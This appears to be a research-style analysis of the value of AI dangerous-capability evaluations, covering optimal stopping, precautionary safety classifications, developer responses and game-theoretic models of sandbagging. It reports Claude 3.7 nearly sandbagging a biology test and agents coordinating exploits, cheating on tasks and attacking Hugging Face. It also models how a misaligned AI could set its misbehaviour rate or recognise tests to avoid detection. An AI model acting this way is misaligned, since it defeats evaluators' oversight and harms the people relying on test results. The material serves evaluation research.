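Testers can shrink a benchmark of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest reduction that Hugging Face's article reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5, which comes from keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. This preserves the ranking of the agents but removes the hardest tasks, and removing those delayed detection in Bova's simulations. A method that works for a leaderboard can therefore work poorly for an early-warning test.

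*EarlyEval* has a similar weakness. It saves steps and tokens by predicting an attempt's outcome before the attempt ends, and it kept overall success rates and rankings stable on three agent benchmarks. But about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A predictor trained on weaker models could wrongly predict that these late successes would fail.

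*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that saves money by running fewer repeated trials. After each batch of trials, optstop calculates a range that should contain the model's true success rate with 97% probability. It stops testing when the range is narrower than a set width, such as 5 percentage points, or when further trials barely narrow it. It applies this rule both to single tasks and to groups of tasks.

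Pilditch tried the program on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 questions and ten repetitions. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, 81% on average, and the scores changed by an average of only 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. For tests scored as pass or fail, the average saving was 73%.

The main danger is stopping too early when successes are rare. If a model has failed every trial so far, its success rate can look precisely measured when the model has merely been unlucky, so optstop requires a range five times as narrow when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Pilditch tested this safeguard on artificial data with a success rate of about 1%. With the safeguard, optstop stopped after 910 of 2,000 trials and its estimate was close to the true rate, while without it, optstop stopped after 120 trials and overestimated the rate fourfold.

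The savings may not carry over to dangerous-capability evaluations. Pilditch used ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and writing, and notes that tests with fewer questions or repetitions will save less. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks make 355 trials, but the program needed 910 on the artificial data. The program might save nothing when a model rarely succeeds. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends first running the full test while the program records when it would have stopped, which would show the real saving at no risk.

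The optstop program also stops at a chosen precision, regardless of the decision that depends on the result. Suppose a developer will restrict any model that succeeds on more than 20% of the tasks. If the range after 50 trials is 50% to 75%, more trials are very unlikely to change the decision, but optstop would continue because the range is still wide. If the range is 18% to 22%, it would stop when a few more trials could matter most. Weighing the cost of each new batch against its chance of changing the decision would leave more money for longer attempts and harder tasks.

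## Precautionary classifications and whether results change decisions

The value of an earlier warning in the last example depended on the chance that someone would act on it, which was assumed to be one half. Some evidence about the real chance comes from cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous capability and added safeguards before knowing whether the model needed them.

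### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's self-imposed rules, ties protections to capability thresholds. The threshold at issue in May 2025 was the ability to give people with a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model also needs them if the company has not yet shown that it is far enough below the threshold. An inconclusive test therefore has the same effect as one showing that the model has reached the threshold, and only a clear negative result lets Anthropic keep its cheaper baseline protections.

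Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the tests, a small uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer summarising Anthropic's results, the control group scored 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic thought too close to its limit of 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

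The trial could hardly have settled the question with ranges that wide. Scores of 38% and 50% would give a ratio of 1.3, while scores of 12% and 76% would give a ratio of 6.3. If the ranges narrow with the square root of the number of participants, distinguishing a ratio of 2.53 from one of 2.8 would have required about 30 times as many people, or roughly 270 in each group.

A sharper test of Opus 4 would have needed a laboratory trial, because a test of written plans doesn't measure whether people can carry them out. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that both of its new models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which a frontier model gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible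 protocol for recovering a virus. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on producing a virus, and a trial of Opus 4 would have needed to be larger than theirs.

The precaution used resources and inconvenienced some users. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers and block a narrow range of biological information. They need what Anthropic calls a moderate amount of extra computing power, and they sometimes block legitimate requests. The company also runs a bug bounty programme and more than 100 security controls that protect the model's weights from theft.

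If a more precise test had cleared Opus 4, Anthropic could have switched these measures off, an option it explicitly kept open. It would have saved only the cost of running them until a later model needed them. Anthropic expected such a model and wanted to practise with the protections first, so some of the development work would have been needed anyway.

A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about the difference between a model reaching ASL-3 and being treated as if it had. This distinction matters to a funder because another test can save the running costs of ASL-3 safeguards only while the classification is provisional.

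### ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's equivalent rules, the Preparedness Framework, have a High and a Critical level. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing. In July it rated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks with a web browser and other tools, High in biology as a precaution. A more precise test would have had the same limited use as for Opus 4, since it could save money only by showing that the system was below High.

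On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

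On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

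OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber capabilities. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but attributes that pause to an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part.

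A perfect test on 7 August would have saved little, because Astra did need the safeguards and OpenAI was already acting as if it did. At most, the test would have confirmed this 25 days sooner. A test before 7 August might have been worth more. OpenAI had to pause some internal work with Astra, evidently because it fell short of the new security requirements, and an earlier warning would have shortened the time that work ran with inadequate security. OpenAI has not reported any resulting harm.

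### Whether a result binds the developer

In all these cases the developer responded to a worrying result by adding safeguards and then released the model. Stopping is much more expensive, and the evidence on whether developers will do it is mixed.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, its February 2026 policy dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The effect of a bad evaluation result now depends partly on how close those competitors are, which Anthropic can't measure by testing its own model.

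According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, ahead of its planned October release, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests measured alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, rather than capability. Even so, the decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a flagship product because of a test result, at least after a summer of public incidents.

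OpenAI's response to an earlier warning was weaker. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI discovered this when the activity caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it in the attack on Hugging Face. A more sensitive test would not have helped much, because OpenAI already had the evidence.

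The share of these cases with a strong response is a poor estimate of the chance of action. Most of the cases are public because the developer announced its response, and ignored results are probably much harder to find than results that led to action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how little companies disclose when disclosure doesn't suit them. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

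### Discounting a test for inaction

The simplest correction is to multiply the value of a test by the chance that someone acts on its result. Suppose the developer in the running example has a 50% chance of ignoring the test and restricting release as before. Test B is then worth 4.8 units instead of 9.6, and the improvement over test A is worth 3.0 instead of 6.0.

This correction is too generous if the developer ignores flags more often than clean results, as commercial pressure would encourage it to do. Suppose it always releases freely after a clean result but acts on a flag only with probability a. With test B, the dangerous models that the test misses cost 3.0 units, the flagged dangerous models that the developer releases anyway cost 27 × (1 − a), and needless restriction costs 1.4 × a. The total is

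expected loss = 30 − 25.6a

The table compares this with what would have happened without a test, and counts all the harm to society.

| Chance that the developer acts on a flag | Value of test B if the developer would otherwise release freely | Value of test B if the developer would otherwise restrict | Value of improving test A to test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.6 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 20.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
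| 50% | 12.8 | −3.2 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 5.1 | −10.9 | 1.2 |

For a developer that would otherwise release everything, the multiplication works and the test can only help. For one that would otherwise restrict everything, the test can do harm, because the developer may start releasing models that pass and also many that fail. Test B is harmful if this developer acts on fewer than 62.5% of flags, and test A if it acts on fewer than 82%. The improvement from A to B is worth 6.0 × a in both columns, so a developer that is going to test anyway still benefits from the better test.

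The chance that a developer acts on a result also differs by action. In the two-step biological example, learning about hands-on help was worth $4.0 billion a year if the decision maker could only adjust safeguards, and $11.8 billion if it could also withhold the model. If the developer would certainly adjust its safeguards but had only a 20% chance of withholding a model that gave such help, the value would be 4.0 + 0.2 × 7.8 = $5.6 billion a year. A change such as Anthropic's in February 2026 affects only the second term.

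### What people pay for warnings

Even people with no commercial reason to ignore a warning do not always act on it or pay the right price for it. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, tested this with 207 people at the University of Arkansas, most of them students. Each participant had $25 and would lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they paid $5 for protection. Participants knew the chance of a black ball, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%.

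Before deciding on protection, participants could buy a hint about the ball's colour, given by a cartoon gremlin chosen at random from a group. Some gremlins always told the truth, some always said "black" and some always said "white", so the mix determined the rates of false alarms and missed warnings. Participants named the most they would pay, from nothing to $5. The computer then drew a random price, and they got the hint only if the price was no higher than their offer, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

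For someone who cares only about average winnings, a perfect hint is worth $1.50 when the chance of a black ball is 10%. A 20% false-alarm rate cuts that to $0.60, while missing 20% of black balls cuts it only to $1.20, because there are few black balls to miss. When the chance is 50%, misses reduce the hint's value more than false alarms do. Participants reduced their offers by about the same amount for both kinds of error, regardless of the chance of a black ball. The next table shows the average difference between what they offered and what the hint was worth.

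| Chance of a black ball | Perfect hint | Missed warnings only | False alarms only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −$0.26 | +$0.19 | +$0.09 | +$0.42 |
| 10% or 20% | −$0.06 | −$0.01 | +$0.61 | +$0.44 |
| 30% or 50% | −$0.46 | +$0.40 | −$0.44 | +$0.40 |

Ugarov and colleagues conclude that people overpay for poor signals and underpay for good ones. The evidence for overpaying is stronger. The $0.61 overpayment is significant at the 5% level and the overall $0.42 overpayment only at the 10% level, while the underpayment for perfect hints is not significant. Across all hints, the average offer was close to the correct value, although only 22% of individual offers came within $0.50 of it. The researchers favor the explanation that many participants simply looked at how many gremlins were dishonest, which 70 participants mentioned when asked about their strategy.

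The participants also misused the hints. When a group contained no gremlins that always said "white", a white hint proved the ball was white, yet 28% of participants still bought protection after one if the group could give false alarms. When a black hint proved the ball was black, about 15% did not buy protection. In 295 of 1,242 cases, participants offered money for a hint that could not affect what they did next.

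A funder using a spreadsheet should do better than a student participant with 45 minutes. But participants overpaid most for signals with many false alarms when the event being signaled was unlikely, and dangerous capabilities are often thought unlikely. A funder who relies on intuition could easily make the same mistake with a cheap test that flags almost every model.

### The dispute over funding better tests

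Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, argued for spending more on tests of AI capabilities in a call for proposals that ran until April 2025. Many developers had promised to take specific steps if their models reached specific capabilities, and people can agree on such promises even if they disagree about how fast AI will advance. The promises depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy thought existing tests were not ready for this use. It wanted tests hard enough that a high score would be convincing evidence of danger, and expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million. Government institutes had already used benchmarks from its previous funding round to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

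At those prices, a grant can be worthwhile even if the chance of action is low. If a unit in the running example is $1 million, a $5 million grant that turned test A into test B would need an 83% chance of action to pay for itself on one decision, but only 8% over ten. In the biological example, the trial Hong and colleagues planned was worth $2.2 billion a year at a prior of 5%, so a $5 million grant for it would need only a 1 in 440 chance of action.

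The critics' more serious objection is that tests have harmful side effects. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that every alarming result that doesn't affect a release makes the next one easier to ignore. If the model then causes no obvious harm, opponents of regulation can say that the testers raised a false alarm. He also thinks that media attention and developers' marketing reward dramatic results, and that the same funders often support both the testers and the groups lobbying for more tests. He wants results to lead to clear recommendations, ranging from unrestricted release to no release.

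A rough calculation shows when the harm from ignored results would outweigh the benefit of a test. Suppose a developer would otherwise release freely and acts on half of all flags, so that test B is worth 12.8 units. The test then has a 17% chance of giving a flag that the developer ignores. If an ignored flag lowered the chance of action on each of the next ten tests by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be 4.4 units. The fall would have to be about 29 points to cancel the benefit, but only just over 3 points if the developer acted on 10% of flags. Leicht wrote when o1 was a recent model, before the precautionary classifications described above. Those classifications weaken his argument for decisions about safeguards, where developers now respond, but much less for decisions about whether to release.

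Others doubt that the results influence decisions. *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Guthmann, 2026) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum whether capability benchmarks do more good than harm. Michael Dickens replied that when safety researchers raise concerns about a result, the people who could act on it carry on as before. He considered faster AI development the biggest harm, because benchmarks attract investment and help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. These forum comments offer no data and concern benchmarks in general. The concern about faster development applies most to tests of AI research ability, which Open Philanthropy's call also covered, since developers want their models to improve at those tasks. It applies less to a private test of help with biological weapons.

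Funders can also pay to make action more likely. CSIS recommends that the US Congress fund secure cyber ranges, controlled biological facilities and access for independent evaluators, and that the government also build ways to act on the risks evaluators find. For a developer that would otherwise release freely and acts on half of test A's flags, replacing test A with test B adds 3.0 units, while keeping test A and raising the chance of action to 70% adds 3.9.

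### When waiting for evidence is the mistake

Better tests take time, and a demand for them can become a reason to do nothing. Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect risks that are hard to measure or have never happened. They compare recent calls for evidence-based AI policy with the campaigns against regulating tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and that record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

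Opponents of Casper and colleagues include Bommasani and colleagues, who hold that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Both sides want more evidence. Casper and colleagues think the first task of regulation should be to produce it, and they list 15 ways to do so.

The value of a test depends largely on whether the developer releases or restricts the model while waiting for it. Suppose the losses in the running example build up evenly over 20 months, at 5 units a month for free release of a dangerous model and 1 unit a month for restricting a safe one. At a prior of 0.3, the expected monthly loss is 1.5 units under free release, 0.7 under restriction, and 0.22 when following test B. If the developer releases the model freely until test B is ready, and the wait is longer than 7.5 months, the total expected loss is higher than under permanent restriction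 without a test. If the developer restricts the model while waiting, using the test is better than permanent restriction as long as the test arrives within the 20 months.

Anthropic added safeguards first and kept testing. The downside was fairly small because it could remove the safeguards later. A precaution that is hard to reverse, such as a permanent ban, needs stronger evidence at the start, because a later test that found no dangerous capability could not undo the losses.

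## When the model can hide what it can do

Waiting for test B makes sense only if a dangerous model can't change its own result. The calculations so far have assumed that it can't, but a model may deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early case in which Claude 3.7 nearly did so. The model had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers to stay below the limit. It then reasoned that the real test might be whether it followed instructions, and submitted correct answers.

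A similar effect can arise without intention. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues cite, researchers bred digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking the rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. For a funder, it makes no difference whether a model reasons about the test or training has selected for passing it. A developer that prepares its model for the test can also produce the same result.

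### The gaming rate in the running example

Let the gaming rate, g, be the chance that a dangerous model which the test would otherwise flag passes because the model or its developer games the test. The test then catches fewer dangerous models:

effective sensitivity = sensitivity × (1 − g)

Specificity stays the same, because a safe model has nothing to hide. With test B's sensitivity of 0.9, the formula for the running example becomes

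value of test B = 12.6 − 30 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − g)] = 9.6 − 27g

A developer that knows g can ignore the test when this is negative, so the test's value to that developer never falls below zero. But one that trusts the advertised accuracy keeps releasing models after clean results and bears the loss.

| Gaming rate g | Effective sensitivity of test B | Chance of danger after a clean result | Value if the developer knows g | Value if the developer trusts the advertised accuracy |
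|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 4.5% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 8.3% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 11.8% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 15.0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 18.0% | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 20.8% | 0 | −3.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 25.8% | 0 | −9.3 |

Free release is the better choice only if the chance of danger is below one in six. Once the gaming rate reaches about 0.36, a clean result from test B no longer brings the chance of danger below that threshold. At a rate of 0.5, the test is worth nothing to a developer that knows the rate. A developer that trusts the test's advertised accuracy would be 3.9 units better off without it.

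Test A reaches its break-even point at a gaming rate of 0.17, which is lower than test B's. Test B can still be the worse choice if it is easier to game. If nothing can game test A, test B is better only if its gaming rate is below 0.22. A funder who compares the two by their advertised accuracy could pay 6.0 units for an upgrade that makes decisions worse.

Suspecting some gaming doesn't protect a developer if the suspicion is too weak to change its decisions. A developer that thinks the gaming rate is 0.2 when it is 0.5 still releases after every clean result, so it loses the same 3.9 units as one that suspects nothing. A developer can also be too suspicious. If it believes the rate is 0.5 when no gaming occurs, it restricts every model and gives up the whole 9.6 units.

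The danger is much smaller when the developer would otherwise release freely. At a prior of 0.1, test B is worth 7.2 − 9g units, where g is the gaming rate. That is still 2.7 units at a gaming rate of 0.5, and it stays positive up to 0.8. The test's value here comes from its flags, and gaming removes some of them but leaves the rest useful. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds its theory on the same asymmetry, that a more capable AI can pass itself off as a less capable one but not the reverse.

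### Which condition has failed

The trusting developer doesn't know how accurate the test is, so it fails that condition from the first section. After a clean result from test B, it compares a loss of 12.6 units for restriction with a believed loss of 3.0 for free release, and chooses free release. The true loss for free release is 16.5, which exceeds the loss for restriction by the 3.9 units shown in the table.

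The theorem still holds for a developer that knows g, because gaming at a fixed, known rate only makes test B less accurate.

The proof's second condition, that the world does not react to the developer's decisions, is also in doubt because the gaming rate may depend on what the developer does with the results. If the developer restricts every model regardless of score, a model gains nothing by hiding its abilities. If the developer then notices that models have stopped hiding their abilities and starts trusting clean results again, models can once more gain by hiding them. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so the problem calls for game theory rather than the analysis of a single decision.

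### A game between the evaluator and the AI

In Kovařík and colleagues' simplest game, an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and sees whether it behaves well. The evaluator then decides whether to deploy a second copy in the real world. If the evaluator doesn't deploy it, both players get 0. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with the evaluator's, gets 1 if it takes its preferred action once deployed. The evaluator gets 1 if the deployed AI behaves well and −1 if it doesn't.

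The outcome depends on whether the AI can tell if it is being tested or deployed. If the test looks exactly like real use, the deployed copy can't tell that it has already passed, which game theorists call imperfect recall. The AI then has to choose one way of acting for both situations.

The paper's example is an AI that writes code. The company tests the AI 1,000 times and deploys it only if it is never caught writing code with a deliberate security hole. Users then give the AI 10,000 tasks. The prior probability that the AI is misaligned is 50%.

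A simple safety argument assumes that a misaligned AI misbehaves at a fixed rate, such as on 1% of tasks. Such an AI would pass 1,000 tests in a row with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so a clean result would leave odds of less than 1 in 20,000 that the AI is misaligned. Kaur used this reasoning to calculate sample sizes for red teams, but it fails if the AI chooses its rate of misbehaviour.

If the AI recognises every test and behaves perfectly until deployment, a clean result is equally likely whether it is aligned or misaligned, so the odds stay at 50:50 however many tests the company runs. In the running example, this is a gaming rate of 1.

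Now suppose the AI can't tell tests from real use at all. It picks a probability p of misbehaving on each task. If it gains 1 from each real task on which it misbehaves, and nothing from behaving well or from not being deployed, it maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p × 10,000

The first factor is the AI's chance of passing, and the rest is what it gains if it passes. The AI's best choice is p = 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it introduces about 10 security holes in 10,000 tasks. The tests catch most misaligned AIs and also limit how many holes the ones they miss introduce.

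### Tests that deter

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) separates two benefits of testing. Testing screens out a misaligned AI that misbehaves during a test, and it disciplines a misaligned AI if the risk of being tested makes it behave well in deployment. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) counts only screening, because it takes the model's behaviour as given.

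Which of the two dominates depends on the AI's preferences. Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, an AI would never misbehave if it valued behaving well on a task just over a thousandth as much as misbehaving on one, because being deployed would be worth too much to risk. If an AI would rather not be deployed than behave well, it misbehaves so often that the tests almost always catch it.

Deterrence weakens quickly when the AI can recognise some real tasks. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that sometimes sees unmistakable evidence of whether a task is a test or real. If real tasks often contain such evidence, its absence suggests a test, so the AI behaves well when unsure and misbehaves only when certain the task is real. Running more tests then doesn't change the chance of catching it. If instead tests often contain such evidence, its absence suggests real use, so the AI misbehaves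 when unsure, and running more tests can help catch it.

With 1,000 tests and the payoffs above, the first pattern begins once about one real task in 1,000 is recognisable, if none of the tests are. The next table applies this to the running example, assuming that the 100 units of harm come from 10,000 equally harmful acts, that the prior probability of a misaligned AI is 0.3, and that the developer releases freely after a clean result and would otherwise restrict.

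| Share of real tasks the AI can recognise | Chance that testing catches it | Harmful acts if released | Value of testing (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | about 10 | 14.0 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 13.7 |
| 10% | 0 | 1,000 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 5,000 | −1.0 |
| All | 0 | 10,000 | −16.0 |

In the second row, a clean result provides no information, so the EVSI is zero. The tests are still worth 13.7 units because they have prevented 99% of the harm. A funder who considered only the EVSI would cancel a programme that was working.

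These high values depend on the harm being spread over many small acts, which describes a biological attack poorly. Suppose instead that a single harmful act does all 100 units of damage, so the AI needs only one success to cause it. Even if the AI can't recognise any real task, its best rate of misbehaviour falls to about one task in 4,200. It passes the tests 79% of the time, and when it passes, it goes on to succeed 91% of the time. Testing is therefore worth −7.5 units to a developer that trusts clean results. The developer would need about 3,400 tests instead of 1,000 to do as well as it would by restricting every model.

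Deterrence can also raise a test's value above the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is an upper limit only for tests that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose restriction costs 20 units whether or not the model is dangerous. Restricting everything then costs 20, and perfect information would cut that to 6, so the EVPI is 14. But if testing deterred every misaligned AI completely, the developer could safely release all its models and avoid the full cost of restriction, making the test worth 20.

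How much of this carries over to dangerous-capability evaluations is uncertain. Many of these tests concern what people could do with the model, and nothing in the game deters a human attacker. Testing may still help indirectly, because a model that hides its knowledge of virology and can't tell a test from real use would have to hide that knowledge from real attackers too. The game also assumes that the evaluator notices every bad act. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that if the AI can do harm in ways that look innocent, it will choose those, and the tests will neither catch nor deter it. They offer their game-theoretic models as illustrations and warn against treating the results as facts about real systems.

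### Counting the total cost of a good outcome

A broader measure of an evaluation's value is how much it lowers the total cost of reaching a good outcome, compared with the cheapest way of reaching it without the evaluation. This measure counts information and deterrence together. It also accounts for the developer's other tools, which can make the same evaluation worth more or less.

Suppose the developer in the running example can also monitor a released model. Monitoring costs 4 units per release and prevents 90% of the harm from a dangerous model. These figures are invented. The table gives the lowest expected total of harm, needless restriction and monitoring that a developer can achieve if it knows the gaming rate.

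| Test available | Total cost without monitoring | Total cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| Test B, no gaming | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Test B, gaming rate of 0.5 | 14.0 | 6.2 |

Monitoring reduces the value of an honest test B from 9.6 units to 2.7, because the two tools are largely redundant. But it raises the value of the gamed test from zero to 0.8, because a clean result too weak to justify free release can still justify release with monitoring. The developer then monitors the models that pass and restricts those that fail.

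The developer also has to stay committed to testing, which can be hard. If tests deter every misaligned AI, none ever fails one, and the money spent on testing starts to look wasted. But if the developer stops testing, misaligned AIs lose that reason to behave well. Deterrence therefore depends on a standing policy of running the tests and acting on the results, so a funder can't estimate its value from one test of one model.

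### What an adviser of unknown alignment is worth

Developers increasingly rely on AI models for advice as well as testing them, and in both cases it is unclear whether to believe what a model reports. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, calculate how much a decision maker can gain from such an adviser. In their example, the decision maker is a doctor choosing which patients get a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

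Suppose the designer knows that 30% of patients need the treatment but not which ones. Without more information, the best choice is to treat nobody. The designer can give the AI a fact about each patient, such as a pattern in their heartbeat, that picks out 30% of them. The AI then reports how this fact relates to the need for treatment.

In the best case, the patients picked out are exactly those who need treatment, an aligned AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.3 per patient. In the worst case, none of them needs treatment, but a hostile AI reports that they all do, so the designer treats them and loses 0.3 per patient. The designer can't detect the false report by checking it against past data, because it still implies that 30% of patients need treatment, which is consistent with everything the designer knows.

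If α is the weight the designer puts on the worst case, which one can read as the probability that the AI is hostile, and p is the share of patients who need treatment, the expected gain is

(1 − α) × p − α × p = p × (1 − 2α)

This holds when p is below one-third. If p is 0.3, the gain is 0.24 when α is 0.1 and 0.06 when α is 0.4. Once α reaches one-half, the gain is zero, and the designer does best by ignoring the AI and giving it no information.

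The designer could limit the damage by choosing a fact that picks out only 10% of patients. But this reduces the possible gain by the same proportion, so a designer who trusts the AI enough to use it at all should use it fully. A compromise makes sense only when the share of patients who need treatment is between one-third and two-thirds. If 40% need treatment, a hostile AI has a second option. It can falsely report that the other 60% need it, and the designer loses 0.6. The designer should then accept that risk only if α is below one-third. If α is between one-third and one-half, it is better to pick out a smaller group of just under 20%.

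The cutoff is one-half because a correct treatment does as much good as a needless one does harm. If a needless treatment did five times as much harm as a correct one did good, the cutoff at low p would be one-sixth. One-sixth is also the highest chance of danger at which the developer in the running example would release a model freely, because both figures come from a loss ratio of 5.

Some kinds of evidence allow a gain even from a less trustworthy adviser. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose facts that can prove a patient needs treatment but never the opposite. A hostile AI then can't select a group in which nobody benefits. With p at 0.3, this raises the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.71, though at α = 0.6 the gain is only 0.007 per patient.

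Fudenberg and Liang's model covers one decision and an AI that is either fully aligned or entirely hostile, leaving partial alignment to future work. Partly aligned advisers may be more useful than these results suggest. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating a task to a misaligned AI can be rational in a specific context if the AI's greater accuracy or wider range of options outweighs the difference in goals. Delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment.

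### When a capable model has a reason to hide

Bergemann and colleagues ask when a developer can get a model to reveal its ability. In their example, the developer evaluates a model and then decides what it may do in deployment. The developer doesn't know the model's ability or its bias, meaning how far its goals differ from the developer's, but the two are related.

If more capable models are less biased, the developer can do as well as if it knew each model's capability and bias from the start. This is plausibly because the developer wants to give capable models more freedom, so a capable model gains by showing what it can do. If more capable models are more biased, Bergemann and colleagues find that trying to elicit the model's ability is futile, and the best policy is to give every model the same permissions, whatever its score.

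A dangerous-capability evaluation looks like the second case, because a high score leads to restrictions. The result doesn't show that every such test is worthless. It assumes a deliberately simple setting in which models respond to these incentives and choose their scores freely, and the paper is a preliminary draft. Still, the result suggests that the gaming rate could be highest for the models that a developer most needs to identify.

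*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) derives sandbagging from a more detailed model of a test. An agent faces a series of tasks and chooses among several actions, each with its own distribution of danger scores. High scores are intrinsically valuable to the agent, but if its running total reaches a limit, the evaluator removes or retrains it. If the total stays below the limit, the agent can act freely for a further period.

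At each step the agent weighs a higher score now against a better chance of reaching the free period. Dyer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it will choose the action most likely to keep it below the limit once its total is high enough. This begins at a lower total when the free period is longer or the agent gains more in each step of it. A rational agent of this kind underperforms without being trained to deceive.

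In the simulations, the test had 50 tasks, each scored from 0 to 90. The agent's most dangerous action scored 78.4 on average and its safest scored 2.4. With limits of 200 and 1,000 points, the agent repeatedly chose actions that scored lower than its best one. It held back sooner and more strongly under the 200-point limit.

A stricter pass mark can therefore make a test less informative. Suppose tightening test B raises its sensitivity from 0.9 to 1 but also raises the gaming rate from 0.2 to 0.35. The effective sensitivity then falls from 0.72 to 0.65, and the value of the test from 4.2 units to 2.1.

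### Telling sandbagging from incompetence

A low score can mean that a model lacks a capability or is hiding it. Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test to distinguish the two using only the sequence of scores, without access to the model's weights. The test calculates how probable the sequence would be from a model that lacks the capability, and how probable it would be from one following the best strategy for surviving the evaluation. If the ratio of the first probability to the second is high enough, the evaluator accepts that the model lacks the capability.

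This test can clear an agent that is sandbagging, or flag one that is honestly incompetent. Moving the cutoff makes one error less common and the other more common. No other test with the same rate of the first error has a lower rate of the second, but this is guaranteed only if the descriptions of how a sandbagging agent and an incompetent agent behave are both exactly right.

Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of each kind of agent. They report the error rates as curves that show the whole trade-off, rather than as a single pair of rates.

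| Limit on the total score | What the limit allows in 50 tasks | How well the test separated the two kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 points (lenient) | at most 12% of answers rated extremely dangerous | almost perfectly, even when the agent expected an enormous free period |
| 200 points | at most two such answers | well for short free periods, worse for longer ones |
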